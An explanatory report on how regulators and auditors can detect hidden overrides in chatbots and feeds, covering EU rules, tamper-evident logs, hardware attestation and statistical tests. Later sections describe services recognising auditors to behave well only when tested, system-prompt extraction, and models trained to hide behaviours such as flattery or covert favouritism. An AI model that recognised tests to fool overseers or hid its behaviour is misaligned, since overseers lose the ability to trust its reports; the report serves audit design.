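### Europe's rules for feeds and moderation

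The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, deals with the older kinds of override in social networks. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.

A platform must explain in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders posts. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but not their numerical weights. A platform can state that replies matter more than likes without revealing that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Very large platforms must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. That feed can still include manual boosts, because a boost can promote the same post to everybody without profiling anyone.

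It is less clear whether a boost for a single account would count as a main parameter. The thousandfold multiplier on Musk's posts in 2023 would have been the decisive criterion for those posts but irrelevant to nearly all others. The platform could argue that it was an exception, not a parameter. The argument for counting it seems stronger, because the rule is meant to tell people why they are seeing something, and for many users that Monday the multiplier was the reason. TikTok's heating is similar, though a general statement that staff sometimes promote videos might satisfy the rule without identifying specific videos.

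A platform that removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account must normally tell the affected user what it did and why, which rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to appeal. This duty covers the quiet demotions that users call shadow bans. Online platforms also send these notices, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs.

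The duty to give reasons applies only when a platform restricts a post. Meta must therefore give an explanation to an ordinary user whose post it removes, but it doesn't have to give anyone a statement when it leaves a celebrity's identical post up for extra review. It must eventually tell a person who reported the celebrity's post what it decided, but it needn't tell them that the account was on a list. The public database also omits posts protected by an exemption, because it records only restrictions.

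### Yearly audits and access for researchers

Exemptions are easier to examine through the DSA's audits. Every year, each very large platform must pay an independent firm to check whether it is meeting its duties. The auditors can demand data and access to premises, and their verdict is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must respond to any recommendations and publish the audit report and its response.

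The Digital Services Act doesn't name exemption lists or manual boosts among the things auditors must examine, so audits can cover them only under broader duties. One of these requires platforms to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". An auditor checking Meta's compliance with it would have good reason to compare how long violating posts from accounts on and off the exemption list stayed online. For a manual boost, the auditor could compare the published parameters with the settings in use.

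Readers of the published reports may not be able to tell whether auditors did this. Platforms can remove confidential information from the public version, as well as details that could create security weaknesses or harm users. If a report doesn't mention cross-check, the auditors may never have looked at it, they may have found no problem, or the platform may have withheld the passage. The Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report, along with the reasons for anything removed from the public version.

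Since October 29, 2025, academics and other qualified researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data if they need it to study systemic risks. In principle, a team could request the history of X's ranking settings and check for the boost to Musk's posts that outsiders tried to detect from public view counts in 2024. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and they would probably contest a request for a list of prominent accounts with special protection.

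### The case against X

The Commission can also investigate platforms directly. It opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and in January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it. It also told X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of that year, and asked for access to some of its commercial APIs.

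The preservation order is unusual among these rules because it concerned logging. While the investigation continued, X had to keep the evidence of what it changed, whether or not it published any of it.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks, shortcomings in its advertising archive, and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The decision didn't settle whether X had dealt properly with the risks of its recommender. In January 2026 the Commission extended that part of the investigation to cover X's move to a recommender based on Grok, and opened a new investigation into the risks of Grok's features on the platform.

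### Which overrides the rules reach

The table compares the main kinds of override against these rules. "US" means the federal purchasing rules, which bind only vendors to the government. "Code" means the Code of Practice, which binds only its signatories, and "DSA" means the duties of very large platforms.

| Override | Must be recorded | Must be shown to officials or auditors | Must be shown to users |
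|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Code: in the model report, but with no history of changes | Code: yes. US: if the agency asks | No specific duty |
| Chatbot blocklist or filter | Code: if it reduces a systemic risk | Code: the topics the model should refuse. US: the types of output restricted, if the agency asks | No specific duty |
| Safety classifier and fallback | Code: if it reduces a systemic risk | Code: as a safeguard. US: if the agency asks; GSA also requires notice of harmful changes | No specific duty |
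| Moderation rule on a platform | DSA: a statement for each restriction | DSA: in audits and on request | DSA: reasons, to the user whose post or account it affects |
| Reranking rule | DSA: no general log, but the Commission can order a company to keep documents | DSA: in audits and on request | DSA: the main parameters, without exact weights |
| Exemption list | No specific duty | DSA: on request, and in audits if relevant to another duty | No specific duty |

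Steering vectors and small add-on weights, which Anthropic named as possible methods for Fable's invisible safeguard, don't fit neatly into any row. OMB's list of changes that resellers may have to disclose includes fine-tuning but not steering vectors, although its examples aren't exhaustive. The Code would require a developer to report such a method if it served as a safeguard against systemic risk. GSA's rule would probably cover such methods most directly, because a vendor that deliberately made its answers less effective for a federal customer would have to report the decline in performance, whichever method it used.

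## Override logs and tests from outside

Officials and auditors who receive a company's system prompt or list of filters still have to check whether it is accurate and complete. They can read the company's internal records, ask for technical proof of what its servers are running, or test the service from outside. Each method misses some overrides that another could catch.

### What a log entry should contain

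A good override log lets someone who had no part in a change work out what users were getting on a given day, and why. Suppose a chatbot has been giving wrong voting deadlines shortly before an election, and staff add a line to its system prompt. The log entry might look like this (all details are invented).

| Field | Entry 412 |
|---|---|
| Text or setting | Added to the system prompt: "Do not state voting deadlines. Link to the state's election website." |
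| Author | Engineer A |
| Approver | Engineer B |
| Reason | Users reported wrong deadlines in three states |
| Scope | Website and phone app, US users, current model only; not the API |
| Start and expiry | October 5, 2026, 14:10 UTC, to November 10, 2026 |
| Tests rerun | 300 questions on deadlines: wrong dates fell from 9% to 1%. 300 other voting questions: refusals rose from 2% to 6% |

On October 20 a user complains that the chatbot won't explain how to vote by post. The engineer on duty searches the log for recent changes to the app and sees in entry 412 that refusals rose in testing. Staff narrow the instruction and record the new wording as entry 419. A researcher who tested the API on October 12 can tell from the instruction's recorded scope that it did not affect the results. On November 10 the software removes the instruction unless somebody renews it.

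The same fields work for other overrides, including exemptions. Staff would record the old and new numbers for a ranking weight, and the strength and trigger for a steering vector. The log should also keep the final text sent to the model, which would have shown the old instructions returning to Grok's prompt in July 2025. In an emergency, the approver's field can stay blank for a few hours, which at least shows that nobody has reviewed the change yet.

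### Hash chains and missing entries

After a scandal, somebody with access to the log might be tempted to change that 6% to 2%. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

h₄₁₂ = H(h₄₁₁, entry 412)

h₄₁₃ = H(h₄₁₂, entry 413)

Here H is the hash function. Changing one digit in entry 412 changes h₄₁₂, which changes h₄₁₃ and every hash after it. If the company gave h₄₁₃ to an auditor in October, the auditor can recompute the chain in December and will get a different number. The auditor needs a copy because a company that held the only one could edit the entry and recalculate every later hash. Sending the auditor a hash each day takes almost no effort and reveals none of the text.

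If an engineer changes the prompt without logging it, the log's existing entries are still consistent with each other, and their numbering has no gap. The company can make unlogged changes harder by configuring its servers to reject any setting without a valid log entry. An engineer would then have to alter the servers' software to avoid the log, so an auditor would need to know which software the servers are running.

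### Signed prompts and signed answers

A company can digitally sign a prompt by combining the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the text has not changed since. *KNOX* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses one signature to tie together the user's prompt, the applicable regulations and the policy derived from them, so nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy.

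*AEX* (2026) proposes adding signatures to ordinary AI APIs. The service signs a statement that links a request to its complete answer, and a trusted intermediary, such as a reseller, can record how it altered the request on the way. This would help a government agency that buys a model through a reseller and doesn't know whether the reseller or the service added an instruction. But as *AEX* acknowledges, the signed record doesn't prove that "no hidden prompt exists" or that the service used a particular set of weights. A dishonest company could sign its official prompt and add another line afterwards.

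*Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that two already sign their models' calls to outside tools, such as search engines or databases. The signatures let the vendor confirm that nobody has tampered with a call, but third parties can't use them to verify where it came from. The paper estimates that a regulator could get other vendors to adopt such signing within 6 to 12 months, while letting third parties verify a call's origin would need further technical standards.

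### Secure hardware and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that protects a program even from the machine's operator. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a protected key to produce an attestation. Anyone with the published program can compute the expected measurement and compare it with the signed one.

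Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a working system of this kind, which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It works in four steps:

1. Apple enters the measurement of each software release in a public log, from which it cannot remove a release without detection.
2. Each server attests to the software it has loaded.
3. The user's device compares the attestation with the public log and encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it.
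4. Researchers download the released software, check it against the log and look for faults.

Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Researchers can therefore see at once that something has changed, but they may have to wait three months to learn what changed. Claude Code's harmful line and Grok's July failure would both have ended long before that deadline.

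Apple designed the system to protect privacy. The equipment that chooses a server receives no information identifying the user, and a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. Apple wants to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised server. This design would also make it hard to run an exemption list on the servers, but it would rule out programs like Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos, which depend on knowing who the customer is.

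The attestation only identifies the software, so if Apple logged a release containing a bad instruction, users' devices would still accept it. The device also assembles the prompt and settings before encrypting them, and the server's attestation wouldn't cover an instruction added at that stage. Apple publishes only part of the security-critical source code, so researchers have to work out much of the rest from compiled programs.

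Users must also trust the hardware's maker, which for much of Private Cloud Compute is Apple itself. Apple (2026) published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined management's claims about how the company prepares the servers, for the period from May 2025 to April 2026. The report covers security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not the instructions that models receive. In June, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced that Google had worked with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA to run part of the system on Google's cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this was still a preview and that Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

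### Proving that a filter ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that a particular safety filter had run. They placed an open-source filter inside secure hardware on Amazon's cloud, then loaded the developer's private agent into it. For each answer, the hardware signed the filter's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer. The researchers then tried altering the filter's code, the attestation and the answer, and verification caught all 210 attempts.

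The protection slowed the filters and the agent's answers by 34% on average, and producing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The secure setup also needed a larger machine, at $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01. Larger services may slow down proportionally less. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on an NVIDIA chip with and without its secure mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, the secure version produced only 3% less text per second, though users waited 16% longer for the first word.

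Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of their filters, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, so a user could receive a valid proof along with a harmful answer. A malicious developer could also study the public code and design an agent that gets past it. The agent's system prompt stays private, so it could contain an instruction like WhatsApp's about regulators without affecting the proof. The agent also called GPT-5.1 through an outside API, so the attestation covered none of OpenAI's overrides.

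*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to whole evaluations. The auditor and the company load the test questions, the model and the testing code into secure hardware, which runs the test and signs the results for a public registry. Users can then verify that they are talking to the model that passed. Neither side has to show the other its secrets, which might have suited ARC Prize, since it wanted to test Fable 5 without handing over its private questions. A prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The signed results would apply only to what was loaded, so if the company left out the system prompt, the auditor would have tested something the company's customers don't use.

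### Comparing a service with a reference

Outsiders who can't get any of this proof can compare a service's answers with those of a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources, or 250 answers each. They measured how similar two answers to the same prompt were by counting the positions at which both had the same piece of text. The distance between the two sources is then

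distance = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q)

where P is the reference, Q is the service and S is the average similarity of pairs drawn from the sources named. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, while answers from different sources match in nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can mix all the answers together, deal them into two random groups and calculate the distance again. If only eight of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the tester concludes that the sources differ.

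In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time, taking the median across several kinds of alteration. These included watermarks and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% level, at which chance would produce about

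31 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3

false alarms, and flagged 11 services. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies tested, which passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and published their code.

A programming mistake or an undisclosed watermark could also cause a service to be flagged, so a flag doesn't prove dishonesty. Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same kind of test. On smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, it did well when a service always used the quantized version, but no better than chance when the service used that version for only 20% of requests.

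An alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, checks how probable each piece of the service's text was according to the reference model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test typically needs 100 answers from the reference model for every answer from the service, and it needs the reference model's internal probabilities. Auditors can get these probabilities for DeepSeek's downloadable models but not for Claude.

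### When the same model fails the test

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made the comparison cheaper by asking models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They tried the test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

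They also kept the model the same and changed its settings or system prompt in 26 ways, running 100 audits for each combination of model and change. GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash often failed after even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. The researchers classed other changes as large, such as giving the model a persona or telling it to prefer the last option on a list. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under these large changes, but Claude and DeepSeek each passed every audit under some of them.

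These alarms are a nuisance to someone trying to catch a reseller that substitutes a cheap model, but they are useful evidence for an auditor looking for overrides because they show that a hidden instruction can change even a choice between colours. However, the auditor can't tell from the test whether the cause is a new prompt, a new model or something else, and a pass doesn't rule out an override.

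The choice of reference is a bigger problem. For proprietary models, Miao and colleagues used the developer's API as the trusted source. If Anthropic or OpenAI adds the same override to its API and every other route to the model, the answers will match. Auditors can compare a closed service's current answers with its earlier ones, but they will find only overrides that changed in between.

### Testing for a known prompt

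A prompt membership test checks whether a service is using a particular system prompt. Levin and colleagues proposed one version in 2025, and Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted it to look for political or religious steering. They put general questions to the same model under two system prompts and converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then averaged the lists for each prompt, measured how similar the averages were, and shuffled the answers to see how much difference chance would produce.

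Some of the altered prompts instructed the model to believe a conspiracy theory and let it influence the answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general, not about the theory. Across all the experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 altered pairs and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unaltered ones. One experiment used Grok 4's published prompt and a version edited to favour a conservative Christian outlook. In that experiment, the test caught all 37 altered pairs and flagged none of the 13 unaltered ones. That is encouraging, but it involved a single edit, and a test with a 20% false alarm rate would still flag none of 13 unaltered pairs about one time in 18.

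The method is also sensitive to trivial changes. Kröger and Barkett note that even typos in a system prompt can trigger it, so a flag doesn't mean that anyone has changed the model's politics. Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 topics every week at a 5% significance level should expect one a week even if nothing changes.

*You've Changed* (2025) tested for added instructions using a simpler signal, the emotional tone of the answers. It compared samples of 3,000 book reviews written by Llama 3 with and without extra text in the system prompt, and found that the extra text changed both the average tone and how much it varied. Tone is easy to measure, but this test would miss an instruction that changes the facts in an answer without changing its tone.

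Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, to help companies detect stolen prompts. They collected 288,000 answers from four families of models on eight sets of tasks. For each task they compared an original prompt with a reworded copy and with an unrelated prompt from the same field. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen answer to the copied prompt scores as more similar to the original than a randomly chosen answer to the unrelated prompt does. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC averaged 0.876 when the copy ran on the same model as the original and 0.725 when it ran on a different one.

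An auditor can combine many weak results. A single question identified a copied prompt about 79% of the time, and a majority vote over 25 questions would be right at least 98% of the time if the questions were independent. But one sentence asking for a formal tone cut the AUC on a short-answer task from 0.978 to 0.547, which is close to chance. If a company published its prompt and added such a sentence, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the company was using a different prompt.

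To run a membership test, the auditor needs a candidate text, such as a prompt from xAI's public repository or one extracted from a model. Extraction often works. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a secret code in the system prompts of 363 models, told each model to protect it, and obtained the code from 296. They could confirm each success because they had planted the code, but an auditor who extracts a commercial prompt can't check the result this way.

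### What random sampling misses

All these tests work best when an override affects many answers. If a rule affects a share q of requests, the chance that n random queries miss it completely is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Anthropic expected its invisible safeguard in Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of traffic, so q is 0.0003.

| Random queries | Chance of missing every affected request |
|---|---|
| 250 | 92.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.1% |
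| 5,000 | 22.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% |

Gao's and Miao's tests both use about 250 answers from the service. With that many random queries, 92.8% of audits would contain no affected answer at all. Even a perfect statistical method with a 5% false alarm rate could therefore detect the safeguard at most

5% + 7.2% = 12.2%

of the time. Even with 10,000 queries, the auditor would still have to tell about three weakened answers from the model's ordinary mistakes.

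The calculation assumes that the queries resemble the company's real traffic and come from many customers. Auditors usually have only a few accounts. If a rule applies only to certain accounts and the auditor has none of them, q is zero for that auditor, who won't detect the rule even with a million queries. Anthropic expected fewer than 0.1% of organizations to be affected. If exactly 0.1% were, an auditor who could borrow accounts from randomly chosen organizations would need almost 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. A random sample of Twitter accounts of the same size would have been even less likely to include Musk's in February 2023.

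Auditors do much better when they know where to look. Suppose that a rule weakens 30% of answers about designing AI chips. Nine questions on that subject would miss it with a probability of only

0.7⁹ ≈ 4%.

With an override log, auditors would know from the scope field which subject an override covers, so nine questions on that subject could reveal as much as 10,000 random ones. Without the log, they can use complaints, leaks and system cards to choose their questions, but they may never think of the right subject.

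### When the service recognizes the auditor

A company can also behave well only during tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software turned on the full pollution controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

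An AI company could hide its overrides from outside testers by adding known auditors to an exemption list, since it already knows which account sent each request and many companies apply different overrides to different accounts. It could also recognize the test questions. Cai and colleagues describe how a service could compare incoming prompts with published benchmarks, send the matches to the advertised model and send all other prompts to a cheaper one. Miao's test would be especially easy to spot, because few customers ask a model to pick a colour 50 times. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method of combining results gives extra weight to the strongest evidence, which helps if the service fails to recognize one of the five questions.

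No statistical method can overcome perfect recognition. If the service answers every audit query exactly as an honest service would, the auditor's data look the same whether the company is honest or not. Any test must then raise the alarm equally often in both cases, however large the sample. If the service recognizes only a share r of the audit queries, the share that can reveal the rule falls from q to

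q × (1 − r).

In the chip example, a service that recognized 90% of the auditor's questions would reduce 30% to 3%, and the auditor would need 99 questions instead of nine. Likewise, if a company gave all its customers a quantized model but recognized 80% of audit queries, only 20% of the auditor's sample would come from the quantized model. At that level, Cai and colleagues' test was no better than guessing.

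Auditors are harder to recognize if they use ordinary accounts and new questions, or collect answers from volunteers who are using the service normally. With inside access, they can also choose which requests to check after the service has answered them. Suppose the company records which overrides it applied to each request and gives the auditor a hash of those records every day. The auditor later picks some requests at random, reads their records and reruns them with the listed overrides. The company can't know in advance which requests the auditor will pick, and it can't change the records afterwards. If 5% of the records are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, rerunning a request seldom reproduces the answer exactly. Cai and colleagues found that commercial services never exactly matched the researchers' own copies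 of two models over 100 questions, even with randomness switched off. The auditor would therefore need to allow for small differences, and a subtle override might pass as one of them.

### Searching for concealed behaviour

The tests so far start from a reference, a known prompt or a suspected subject. An auditor may have none of these and want to know whether a model has any hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator can find such behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model at length and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

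With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write varied opening texts for the target to continue. The choice of tool also affected which behaviours the investigator found. In ordinary chat, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could instead read transcripts from an automated auditing program, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 attempts and the deference in 41.

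A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, would probably find more. But these investigators had advantages that outsiders seldom have. They knew that each model was hiding something, they could set the system prompt, and some tools let them look inside the model. Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but brought much smaller gains on models trained with example conversations.

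All the behaviours in *AuditBench* were trained into the models, so its success rates don't apply directly to overrides. Some overrides should be easier to find, because a company can switch them off for an auditor, who can then compare the answers with and without them. Others should be harder to find, because a rule aimed at other accounts might never affect the auditor's, whereas every investigator in the experiment was talking to a model that had the hidden behaviour. Tools that examine the model's internal activity would not help with a blocklist that acts after the model has finished its answer.
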